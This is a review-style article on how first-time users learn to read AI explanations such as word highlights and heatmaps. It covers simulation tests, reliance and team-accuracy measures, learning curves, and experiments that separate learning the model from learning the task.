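# Learning to use AI explanations: practice, first impressions and the effect of tutorials

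## What a first-time user of AI explanations has to learn

An AI explanation is information that accompanies a machine-learning model's output and is meant to help a person understand why the model gave that output. The field that designs and tests these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Much of the field assumes that people who can see what influenced a model's output will use its advice better and catch more of its mistakes. That depends on whether they understand the explanation, and first-time users often don't.

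A newcomer has to decide whether a hotel review is genuine or fake. The review opens with "You made Chicago a wonderful stay!" and goes on to praise the room. Seven different words are red, including "Chicago", "my" and "will", and three more ("on", "that" and "very") are green. Red means that the model links the word with fake reviews, green means that it links the word with genuine ones, and a darker shade means a stronger link. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) used this screen in experiments on spotting fake reviews, reported in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*. A plausible reason for the red on "Chicago" is that people who invent a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention particular places, but the screen doesn't show this reason. Lai and colleagues also asked 16 engineering graduate students to think aloud while doing the task. Twelve of them had studied sample reviews with coloured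 words, and all twelve were confused about why those words were linked with fake or genuine reviews. They made up their own reasons so that they would have something to remember.

### Forms of explanation

The coloured words are a feature attribution, an explanation that marks which parts of an input (words, pixels, time points) most influenced the model's output. Some attributions also show the direction of each part's influence, as red and green do here. Others use shades of a single colour to show only importance, so the user has to work out the direction.

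A system can also show similar examples, which are past cases that resemble the current one. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) did this with the same hotel task by showing two other reviews, one genuine and one fake, below the review in question. Concept explanations group many small features into ideas a person could name, such as complaints about the staff, and show how far each idea moved the model towards an answer. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) applies this approach to models that sort texts into classes.

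Written reasons are sentences in which a language model explains its own answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls them self-generated rationales and compares them with feature attributions put into words. They are the easiest form of explanation to read, which makes them risky, because a model can write a fluent reason that had no part in producing the answer. A survey by Ma (2024), *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, adds two other forms, if-then rules and counterfactuals. Counterfactuals show how the output would change if the input changed.

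### What there is to learn

A newcomer has to learn what the display means, how it relates to the model's output, and when to distrust the model or the explanation. People can manage one of these and fail at another.

People can fail to understand even the display. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people line graphs with a heatmap, a band of colour over the part of the curve that supposedly decided the AI's answer. A peak in that part meant Class A and a valley meant Class B. The colour marked only the location, so participants had to look at the curve underneath to see whether it was a peak or a valley. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, 23 participants described only the heatmap (for example, that the AI "focused on the hot areas") and named no feature of the curve.

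To relate the display to the output, a user needs a mental model, which is their own picture of how the AI decides and where it fails. The main model behind the hotel screen gives every word a fixed weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and uses the total to label the review "fake" or "genuine". A user who knows this can infer that "Chicago" counts the same in any sentence, that word order doesn't matter, and that the ten coloured words are only the heaviest items in a longer sum. The colours in this case come directly from the weights. For more complicated models, explanations are usually approximations and can be somewhat inaccurate. Explanation correctness, also called faithfulness or fidelity, is how closely an explanation matches what drove the model's output. Users normally can't check it.

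Distrust is harder to learn, because either the model or its explanation can be wrong when the other is right. The hotel model misjudges about one review in seven, and its explanation may be correct even on those reviews. Baer and colleagues point out that an explanation can describe the model accurately but still be wrong about the task, for instance when the model has picked up a spurious pattern. "Chicago" could easily become such a case, because all the reviews in the data were of Chicago hotels. Lai and colleagues note that in a review of a New York hotel, the word might be part of a specific comparison of the sort a real traveller writes. The model would still count it as a sign of fakery, and the screen would still colour it red.

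An AI can also give a correct answer with an incorrect explanation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, discusses this combination. A user who rejects every answer with an odd-looking explanation will reject some correct answers.

### Measuring understanding

In forward simulation, a person predicts what the model will output, and the share of correct predictions is used to measure understanding. In Baer and colleagues' test, participants saw a curve with its heatmap, but not the AI's answer, and predicted whether the AI would put the curve in Class A or Class B. Guessing would give 50%. In a variant called counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input with its output and explanation, then predicts the model's output for an altered input.

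What a test measures depends on whether the explanation stays on screen. Baer and colleagues kept the heatmap visible, so their score reflects how well people could use it while looking at it. *ConSim* (2025), a framework for testing concept explanations, shows them only before the test, to avoid giving away the labels of the new inputs. Its score reflects what the learner retained. *ConSim* also uses language models in place of human learners, an increasingly common practice because studies with people are slow and expensive. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanations altogether. Even when they don't, their scores are poor evidence of how a human newcomer learns.

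Predicting an AI's answer is a different task from making good decisions with its help. Team accuracy measures the second, as the share of final decisions a person gets right when they can see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested both tasks with the same 24 photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on each plate. Some participants predicted the AI's judgement, with the true fat content shown on the screen. Others made the judgement themselves, with access to the AI's recommendation.

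The results from prediction tasks did not carry over to real decisions. People who predicted the AI's output trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar plates. People who made real decisions trusted and preferred explanations that listed ingredients, even though they recognised the AI's errors better with the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that prediction tasks force participants to attend to the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can ignore it. That seems right, and it means a high forward simulation score measures what a person can do with an explanation, which may be more than the person does with it in ordinary use.

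### Measuring reliance

The remaining measures concern whether a person follows the AI when they should. Over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person follows. Under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the person rejects. Appropriate reliance is following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no answers in 20 cases and is right in 15. A user follows 13 of the 15 right answers and 4 of the 5 wrong ones. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one means choosing the right one, so the user makes 13 + 1 = 14 correct decisions, one fewer than the AI alone. Somebody then warns the user that the AI makes mistakes. The user becomes more cautious and follows 10 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones, which gives 10 + 2 = 12 correct decisions.

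| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 13 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 13% | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| After the warning | 10 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 33% | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Following every answer | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0% | 15 of 20 (75%) |

An experimenter who measured only over-reliance would call the warning a success, because it helped the user catch one more of the AI's errors. But it also led the user to reject three more correct answers. Team accuracy alone is misleading in the other direction, because a user who follows the AI blindly gets the best score in the table.

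Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, explain why a person's final accuracy can't be determined from how often they follow the AI. Final accuracy is the share of cases in which the person correctly follows the AI plus the share in which they correctly override it. If the AI is right in 7 cases out of 10, a person who follows exactly 7 of its answers can have a final accuracy from 40% to 100%, depending on which 7 they follow.

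The same reasoning shows what the warning did to the user in the table. Someone who followed 17 of the 20 answers picked at random would expect 13.5 correct decisions, and the user, who also followed 17, had 14. Someone who followed 13 at random would expect 11.5, and the user had 12. So the user was half a case better than guesswork before the warning and half a case better after it. The warning made the user follow less often and added nothing to the user's ability to tell good advice from bad. (These figures are invented; how real warnings work is a matter for trials.)

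Researchers count reliance in different ways, so two papers can both report "over-reliance of 40%" and mean different things. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The first answer shows whether the person already agreed with the AI, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance can't be inferred when they did. Under the definition above, someone who would have called a fake review genuine anyway, and then sees the AI make the same mistake, counts as over-reliant. A stricter scheme leaves that case out. One formula in Raees and Papangelis's review divides by the number of cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed.

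### Kinds of practice and teaching

In practice with feedback, a person works through cases and learns the answer after each one. Baer and colleagues gave participants 20 such cases, then tested them on 20 without feedback. People learn about the AI if the feedback gives the AI's answer, and about the task if it gives the true answer. The two answers were the same in this study because the simulated AI was always right, but with a real model they will sometimes differ. Practice without feedback is common at work. A judge who decides on bail, for example, may not find out for a long time, or ever, whether a decision was sound.

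A tutorial teaches users before the task through written rules, example explanations or both. An example explanation is a sample case shown with the model's output and an explanation of that output. Lai and colleagues tried rules drawn from scientific papers on fake reviews, sets of ten example explanations, and a combination of the two. The examples were also partly practice, because participants had to judge each sample review before they saw the answer.

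Failure training, which also comes before the task, shows people which kinds of cases the model gets right and which it gets wrong. An ordinary tutorial may not show this. The model had classified all of Lai and colleagues' sample reviews correctly, so a participant could finish the tutorial without seeing the model fail.

In-task guidance is reference material or a prompt that stays available while the person decides. The students who thought aloud wanted such guidance. All four who had studied only the rules felt there were too many to remember, and one called the tutorial helpful, "but it's just hard not being able to reference it". In a later experiment, some participants could open the rules while they judged reviews.

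### Why a study of training needs an untrained group

To measure the effect of a tutorial, an experimenter has to compare people who take it with people who do the same task without it. If everyone takes the tutorial and then gets 70% of the cases right, the experimenter can't tell whether they would have got 70% without it. Testing people before and after the tutorial helps only partly, because scores can also rise when people practise, get used to the screen or happen to get easier cases later. The experimenter also has to assign people to the two groups at random, since those who choose to take a tutorial may be keener or more able to begin with.

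Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) make the same case for explanations in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*. They recommend an experiment in which everyone performs the same task, but a randomly chosen group does it without the explanation. They would also measure the performance of the person alone, the machine alone, and the person with the machine's output but no explanation. The machine-alone figure is easy to forget, but it matters because an explanation can help people a great deal and still leave them less accurate than the model alone.

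In one of the three experiments that Lai and colleagues ran, all 480 participants took the same tutorial and were then randomly assigned different amounts of on-screen help. Comparing the groups therefore measures the effect of the on-screen help, but not the effect of the tutorial. The other two experiments did include untrained participants.

People who learned from sample reviews had judged ten of them and seen the answers before the test began, while untrained participants went straight to the test. If the trained group does better, the cause might be the coloured words, the revealed answers or the practice. Separating these causes requires further groups that receive only some of them.

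## Experiments that follow users' performance from case to case

A learning curve plots performance against the number of cases a person has worked through. It can show how quickly people learn to use an explanation and how good they become. But most published curves are group averages, which can climb steadily even when nobody in the group improved steadily. To interpret a curve, readers also need to know how individual scores were spread.

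### Twenty practice cases with a heatmap

Baer and colleagues wanted to know how inaccurate an explanation can be before people stop learning from it. They needed a task with a known correct explanation, so they generated the line graphs themselves. Each graph was a random walk (a line that wanders up and down in small random steps) with one peak or valley added at a random position. The random walk itself had bumps of about the same size, so the added peak or valley was hard to find without the heatmap. The simulated AI's answer depended only on whether a peak or a valley had been added.

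They then shifted the heatmap sideways by different amounts. One group saw heatmaps that fully covered the extra peak or valley (100% correct). In the other three groups, the overlap was 85%, 70% or 55%, and the rest of the colour lay on a neighbouring stretch that was irrelevant to the answer. The style and strength of the colouring were the same in all four groups. Everyone had the same 20 practice cases with feedback and 20 test cases without it.

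| Heatmap correctness | People | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Guessing on 20 cases would give a mean accuracy of 50% with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the two groups with the worst heatmaps did little better than chance. Users' accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% heatmap correctness than at 100%. It did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a further drop of ten points or more. The gap between 100% and 85% may be due to chance. Heatmaps therefore seem to stop being useful somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, at least in this task.

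A heatmap covering 70% of a peak is nearly useless, plausibly because the shift draws attention to a slope. The left side of a peak rises, but so does the right side of a valley, and the heatmaps were shifted left or right at random. Someone who looked for rising or falling lines would therefore get contradictory feedback. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because it had no group without heatmaps. Baer and colleagues note that they can't tell whether the poor heatmaps were merely uninformative or drew people away from the right place.

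Scores were also split within the groups, which the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, scores tended to cluster near the top or near 50%, although the median was 70% and some people fell in between. Twenty-three of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test cases right, which someone guessing would do about once in 170 attempts. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%. Worse heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who learned the task, and the rest stayed near chance whichever heatmap they saw. It is unknown why so many people failed even with fully correct heatmaps.

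During practice, only the group with fully correct heatmaps rose above chance. The 95% confidence interval around its average was entirely above 50% by case 7 and stayed there. In the other three groups, the interval included 50% throughout. When asked how their approach had changed during practice, most participants described trial and error, reported no change or said they had found no pattern.

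Few people could state the rule, and some who used it successfully could not. Of the 23 high scorers with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named peaks and valleys, nine described something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. At 85% correctness, nine of the 17 people who named the rule still scored below 80%. Part of this mismatch may be noise, because the pattern is hard to put into words and a brief mention of "peaks" could count as a correct answer. Still, asking users to describe how an AI works is a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict its output.

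Asking users whether they understand the AI is a worse test of learning than measuring their performance. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of the group whose heatmaps were 70% correct and 37% of the group whose heatmaps were 55% correct, although both groups were close to guessing and had just had 20 rounds of feedback showing how often they were wrong. Participants rated five statements about the explanations, and all five ratings rose with participants' accuracy only in the group with fully correct heatmaps (correlations of .28 to .43). Even in that group, the correlations held mainly among people who scored 80% or more and were close to zero among the rest. These subgroups are small, but the pattern suggests that a user's confidence is least informative when the user has learned nothing.

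### How learning curves mislead

Baer and colleagues' practice curve is cumulative. Its value at case 10 is the average over cases 1 to 10, so it lags behind people's current performance. Suppose someone gets 50% of the first ten cases right by guessing, then finds the pattern and gets 90% of the next ten right. The cumulative score after case 20 is (5 + 9) / 20 = 70%. In general, if accuracy jumps from *p* to *q* after case *m*, the expected cumulative score after a later case *n* is *q* − (*q* − *p*) × *m*/*n*. Because the early guesses stay in the average, this person would need 40 cases to reach a cumulative score of 80%.

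Case 7 is when the experiment could first detect that the group was learning, but a typical participant may have learned later or not at all. By then the 51 people had made 357 predictions, which gives a margin of error of at least five percentage points, so the average had to reach about 55% to be distinguishable from chance. The average could reach that level if one person in eight was scoring 90% and everyone else was guessing.

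Averaging over people causes a separate problem. In the invented example below, each of four learners has a 50% chance of being right until they find the pattern and a 90% chance afterwards.

| | Cases 1–4 | Cases 5–8 | Cases 9–12 | Cases 13–16 | Cases 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Carla | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
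| Dev | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Average of the four | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Cumulative average of the four | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| Average if four more people never learn | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% |

The average rises in ten-point steps, though no one in the group ever scores 60%, 70% or 80%. The last two rows are identical. A curve that ends at 70% can come from a group in which everyone has reached 90% or one in which half the people are still guessing.

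*Slow or sudden*, a review of learning research in neuroscience, traces the complaint about group averages back to animal experiments in the 1930s. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners whose scores each jumped from about 50% to nearly 100% at a different moment, yet the group's average rose gradually. Smith and Ell then lined up the simulated learners by the moment each began a long run of high scores, and averaged again. The result, called a backward learning curve, showed the jump clearly.

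Real people's accuracy jumped in the same way in an experiment that Smith and Ell reanalysed, in which participants sorted striped patterns into two categories by a simple rule. In the backward curve, accuracy averaged 56% before the jump and 97% after it, and most of the change came between one block of six trials and the next. Backward curves can exaggerate such jumps, because the researcher picks the moment when scores become high, but Smith and Ell found in further simulations that this bias was negligible for a jump of this size.

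Sudden learning makes sense when there is a rule to find. *Revisiting the learning curve (once again)* describes a theory in which people try out simple rules one at a time, so each person improves abruptly at an unpredictable point. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, found a different pattern in 25,280 individual curves of 500 measurements each, drawn from four cognitive tasks. These curves were best described as a series of gradual improvements with breaks between them. Performance dipped briefly at a break and then usually rose above its earlier level, as one might expect when someone changes strategy.

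The heatmap task looks like rule learning. A person can realise in a moment that a peak means Class A, and the test scores form two clusters, as one would expect if some people realised this and others didn't. Baer and colleagues have published their data, so someone could draw backward curves for the practice cases, but with only 20 right-or-wrong answers per person, the curves would show only roughly where the jumps occurred.

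### Practice in several sessions

In an earlier experiment, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict how a model would classify images. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some groups also saw a feature attribution for each training image, while others received no explanations. Nobody saw an attribution during the test, so the scores reflect what people had retained.

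The experiment used three tasks with about 240 people in each. One model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background (snow or grass) rather than the animal. Another separated the leaves of two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third confused kit foxes with red foxes, and it had misclassified half the fox images shown. Colin and colleagues tested six attribution methods. The table shows one of them, SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over many slightly altered copies of an image.

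| Share of the model's answers predicted correctly | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, no explanation | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Huskies and wolves, SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% |
| Leaves, no explanation | 70.1% | 76.8% | 78.6% |
| Leaves, SmoothGrad | 83.0% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| Foxes, no explanation | 58.8% | 62.2% | 58.8% |
| Foxes, SmoothGrad | 50.3% | 55.0% | 61.4% |

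Most of the benefit appeared after the first five images. With huskies and wolves, people who saw SmoothGrad were 13 points ahead of people without explanations in session 1 and 15 points ahead in session 3. With leaves, the lead shrank from 13 points to 8, because people without explanations were learning too. Each figure comes from roughly 210 predictions, so differences of a few points between sessions mean little. These results don't suggest that the advantage of explanations grows with practice, at least over 15 training images.

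The explanations had to be informative to help. Some participants saw a map that highlighted the visually striking parts of each image but was unrelated to the model. On huskies and wolves, they did slightly worse than people who saw no map, so the real attributions probably did not help simply by making people look harder.

None of the six methods helped with the foxes. The SmoothGrad group's 11-point improvement over the three sessions may not reflect learning, since the group started below the one without explanations and ended about level with it. Colin and colleagues suspect that attributions fail here because they show which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which features of those parts mattered. A heatmap on a fox's ear, for example, doesn't show whether the model responded to the ear's size or shape. In support, they found that attributions helped less when the highlighted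 regions of the two classes looked alike, though this is a correlation over only three tasks. Baer and colleagues' participants faced the same difficulty, since their heatmap also marked only a location.

In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 335 people predict an AI's classification of, for example, a wine from five measurements such as alcohol and acidity. One group saw no explanations, a second saw bars showing how much each measurement mattered, and a third saw bars that also pointed towards one answer or the other, which leaves much less to work out. Participants did two sessions, each with ten practice cases with feedback and then 36 test cases. Half of the test cases came with the explanation and half without.

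After the bars were removed, people who had practised with either type still made better predictions than people who had practised without explanations, though which differences were significant varied between the three datasets. So they had learned something about the AI from the bars, as some of Colin and colleagues' participants had from attributions. Rawshan and colleagues also compared each person's answers with several possible strategies. With directional bars on screen, everyone who wasn't answering at random seemed to add up the bars. Without them, only 32% to 65% (depending on the dataset) still seemed to estimate and add up each measurement's influence. The others relied on a few measurements and ignored the rest, like people who had never seen an explanation.

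Rawshan and colleagues then used their model of these strategies to simulate users who had practised on one to 13 cases. Simulated users who could see directional bars were as accurate after one case as after 13, while those tested without explanations improved for a while and then levelled off. Rawshan and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, since real users may behave differently, but it fits the other experiments. People need practice to work out what the display doesn't show, and directional bars show nearly everything that matters for predicting the answer.

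### Faster improvement and better performance

A steep learning curve can reflect a bad start. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) studied 38 people playing Overcooked-AI, a video game in which a person and an AI-controlled cook make soup in a cramped kitchen. The explanations were short announcements of the AI cook's current subtask, such as fetching an onion. Fourteen people read them on screen, ten heard them through a synthetic voice, and fourteen got none. Everyone played four 80-second games.

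Scores rose by 11.2 points per game with audio explanations, 8.0 with text explanations and 4.6 with none. The differences among the three groups were not statistically significant (*p* = .151), nor was the difference between the two explanation groups combined and the group without explanations (*p* = .087). The experiment had so few participants that it could reliably detect only large effects. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the AI faster.

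People with explanations may have started behind and at best caught up. Average scores were 125 without explanations, 116 with audio and 113 with text, although this difference wasn't significant either. If these averages cover all four games, straight lines with the reported slopes would rise from about 118 in the first game to 132 in the fourth without explanations, from about 99 to 133 with audio, and from about 101 to 125 with text. The announcements may have distracted people at first, or the groups may have differed by chance. A practice game without announcements would have helped to settle this, but the experiment didn't have one.

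Practice taught at least one player to distrust the explanations. The AI cook chose its subtask again at every moment, so it often dropped a plan right after announcing it. In the last two games, a player in the text group noticed that the cook said "it was going to do A and then did B or C", and began to watch its movements instead. Another text-group player didn't notice the announcements until the final game. A single slope for the text group combines people who were learning from the explanations, people who were learning to ignore them and people who hadn't yet noticed them.

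Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, compared useful explanations with empty ones. Their 189 participants chose the age at which fictional people should start drawing Social Security, the US public pension. Starting later brings higher monthly payments but fewer of them. After each of ten practice cases, every group saw the best answer. One group saw only that. A second also got an empty ("placebic") explanation, for example that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". A third also got an "actionable" explanation, for example that the person will live long and should therefore wait for higher payments. Participants then completed ten test cases without explanations.

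| Average error in years | Practice | Test | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 | 0.36 |
| Empty explanation | 3.36 | 3.05 | 0.31 |
| Actionable explanation | 2.95 | 2.52 | 0.43 |

On the test, the actionable group made significantly smaller errors than the group with empty explanations. It also made smaller errors than the group with no explanations, but this difference was not quite significant (*p* = .073), although it earned significantly more in bonuses for accuracy. Empty explanations were no better than none, but people were about as satisfied with the AI that gave empty explanations as with the AI that gave actionable ones.

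Shymanski and colleagues stress that the actionable group also improved the most from practice to test, but its improvement exceeded that of the group without explanations by only 0.07 years, less than a month. Every group improved, and most of the improvement must have come from practice and from seeing the right answers, which participants still saw during the test. The actionable group was already ahead in the practice phase. It may have learned from its first few explanations, an effect that an average over ten cases would hide, or it may have been slightly better from the start. It also learned mostly about pensions, not about how an AI decides.

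### Correcting the model less often

Practice can change how often people correct an AI, as well as how well they perform. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) recorded these corrections. The models in the study first estimate concepts that a person can name, then use them to choose an answer. A blackjack model, for example, estimates the total of the player's cards and then suggests a move. Some participants could change the estimates with sliders and watch the suggestion update. Twelve doctors used a model of this kind to judge ten images of skin conditions, and 104 other people, mostly university staff and students, used one to play 14 games of blackjack.

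In both experiments, people generally moved the sliders less as time went on. They may have been exploring how the model worked and stopped when they knew enough, or they may have become tired or bored. Tired or bored people should have made fewer changes of every kind, while people who had learned how the model worked should have stopped experimenting but continued to fix its mistakes.

The blackjack results look more like learning. People changed correct estimates less often as they played, apart from one unexplained spike in game 13, while changes to wrong estimates stayed at around two per move. Furby and colleagues conclude that people weren't merely losing interest, though they accept that part of the decline may have come from the sliders' novelty wearing off.

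This is good evidence against general fatigue, but much weaker evidence of learning. A player can see that the model has misread a card just by looking at the card, and can fix the error without understanding how the model chooses a move. A player who got bored with experimenting but still corrected obvious mistakes would produce the same pattern. A better test would have been to ask players to predict the model's suggestion early on and again later. Moving the sliders also did not lead to significantly better decisions.

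The doctors' results are even less informative. Only seven of the 12 moved any sliders, and two people made nearly 60 of the 93 changes, so the group's curve mostly reflects those two. Among doctors who saw only concepts and sliders, slider use fell at first and then recovered, which neither explanation predicts.

Rawshan and colleagues checked for fatigue more directly, in a longer experiment. The share of participants whose answers looked random was 14.3% in the first session and 14.0% in the second. These people may never have been trying, but there is no sign that others gave up as the experiment went on.

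### Long practice, real stakes and missing feedback

All of these experiments were short. Half of Baer and colleagues' participants finished within about 12 minutes, Colin and colleagues' took five to eight, and the four kitchen games lasted just over five minutes in total. Even Rawshan and colleagues' two sessions took about 35 minutes. Someone who uses an AI tool at work could see more cases in a day than these participants saw in a whole experiment. The experiments can't show whether people who were still guessing after 20 cases would have found the pattern after 200, or whether those who found it would remember it a month later. Donner and Hardy's curves, by comparison, were useful for detecting changes of strategy because they included 500 measurements per person.

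Mistakes also had few consequences for participants. Baer and colleagues paid everyone a flat £3. Shymanski and colleagues rewarded accuracy with a bonus that shrank by a quarter for each year of error, but the answers had no consequences beyond that. The doctors looked at real images of skin conditions, but no patient was waiting for the diagnosis. People might study explanations more carefully if errors mattered more, though they might also have less time to do so.

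The most important gap is the lack of evidence on practice without feedback. Baer and colleagues, Colin and colleagues, Rawshan and colleagues, and Shymanski and colleagues all showed participants the right answer or the AI's answer during training. Several removed feedback for the test, but only after people had practised with it. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), for instance, included a phase of 30 cases without feedback in a study of counterfactual explanations. Understanding improved significantly only for people whose explanations gave a range of values that would change the outcome, not for those whose explanations gave a single value.

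Such a phase can show what people have already learned, but not whether they would have learned it without being told the answers. Baer and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that they would. People given a heatmap that was 70% correct had not learned how the AI decided after 20 rounds of immediate feedback, yet 40% of them thought they had. A user who never sees the right answers would be even less likely to discover the mistake.

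## Experiments that separate learning the model from learning the task

Suppose someone judges whether fifty hotel reviews are fake, with help from an AI that colours words to explain its predictions, and gets 60% of the first ten right and 80% of the last ten. The learning curve alone doesn't show whether they learned to read the coloured words or became better at spotting fake reviews themselves, in which case they would now score 80% without the AI.

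Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish three things a person can learn about a case: the true answer, *f*(*x*), the model's answer, *g*(*x*), and whether the model is wrong, meaning *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*). Most explanations come from the model, so on their own they carry information only about *g*. Chen and colleagues prove that such explanations can't improve a person's grasp of the true answers or the model's errors unless the person brings some knowledge of the task. For example, to judge whether "Chicago" should count as a sign of a fake review, a reader has to know something about how people write fake reviews.

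Learning the model is hard to separate from learning the task, because people who learn the task also get better at judging explanations. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the AI's own classification as feedback, so their practice curves measure learning about the model.

### Testing people without the AI before and after practice

In a test-practice-test experiment, people judge some cases alone, practise with the AI, and then judge new cases alone. They can't follow the AI's advice in either test, so a better score in the second suggests they know more about the task. A randomly chosen control group practises without the AI.

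People can improve a lot through practice alone. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people puzzles in which they had to put six objects in order. During the practice phase, some could pay a small penalty to have an AI reveal the position of one object, without an explanation. The 75 people who never used this help went from 2.03 correctly placed objects per minute to 3.86, an increase of 90%. (Of these, 42 had no access to the AI and 33 chose not to use it.)

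People's performance with the AI also poorly predicted how well they could do alone. When Wu and colleagues predicted final scores from practice scores, their predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for those who hadn't.

Taking the AI away also changes the screen, which may disrupt people who have got used to the layout. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, allowed for this in an experiment on fractions with 667 people. The AI group had a chatbot in a sidebar during practice. The control group had a sidebar with worked solutions they had already seen, and lost it when the AI group lost the chatbot.

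Even a well-controlled experiment of this kind measures only what people know about the task, which they can learn from an AI without learning how it decides or how to read its explanations. The test may also fail to distinguish someone who has learned the task from someone who has learned to imitate the AI. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, a person who reproduces all its answers, including the mistakes, will score 90% on the unaided test. A person who has mastered the task but knows nothing about the AI will predict 90% of its answers by giving the correct answer every time. In a test of 20 cases, only the two that the AI gets wrong would distinguish these two people.

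### How much the AI's answers teach on their own

An AI's correct labels serve as worked examples, so people may learn from them whether or not they understand the AI's explanations. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, studied this with 576 medical trainees who were learning to recognise lung cancer on CT scans. The trainees attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, then judged 30 scans as benign or malignant. The AI outlined the suspicious nodule, estimated the probability of cancer and listed seven features, such as the nodule's volume and composition. It was right on 25 of the 30 scans. The trainees were not tested before the training, so comparisons between groups rely on random assignment.

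In the first experiment, trainees who had the AI in their workshop later judged 71.0% of the scans correctly without it, compared with 67.8% for trainees who never had it. The second experiment compared three groups of 80 on the last 15 scans, which everyone judged alone.

| AI help received earlier | Accuracy on scans 16–30 |
|---|---|
| None | 77.8% |
| Outline and probability only, during the workshop | 82.4% |
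| Full display, while judging scans 1–15 | 87.7% |

Trainees who saw only the outline and the probability were still 4.7 points more accurate than those who saw nothing (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.6), so they didn't need the list of features to learn from the AI. He and colleagues write that the effect was smaller than with the full display in the first experiment, but on accuracy it was larger (4.7 points against 3.2). The two figures come from different trainees and different scans, and neither experiment compared the two displays directly, so we can't tell whether the features helped accuracy, hindered it or made no difference. The features may have helped trainees judge how sure to be, because confidence matched accuracy better after a workshop with the full display but not after one with the reduced display.

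The largest gain, 9.9 points, came from using the AI on 15 scans. He and colleagues suggest that trainees learned by comparing their reading of each scan with the AI's. That is plausible, but nobody used a reduced display at this stage, so the gain could again have come mostly from the answers.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested the value of explanations more directly by making some of them wrong. Their 160 participants, in groups of 40, classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six alone, twelve with or without help, and then six more alone. The AI's answer was always right. A language model wrote the explanations, and the incorrect ones justified the right answer with features of another style.

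| Help during practice | First test | Practice | Final test | Change between tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points |
| Answer only | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points |
| Answer and correct explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.8 points |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.3 points |

People who saw incorrect explanations scored nine points lower on the final test than people who saw correct ones, but they had started nearly seven points behind. The nine-point difference wasn't significant (*p* = .085), and neither was the difference in improvement. People improved no more with correct explanations than with answers alone. These scores give little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that incorrect explanations damage what people can later do by themselves. With six photographs per test and 40 people per group,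 the experiment could easily have missed moderate harm.

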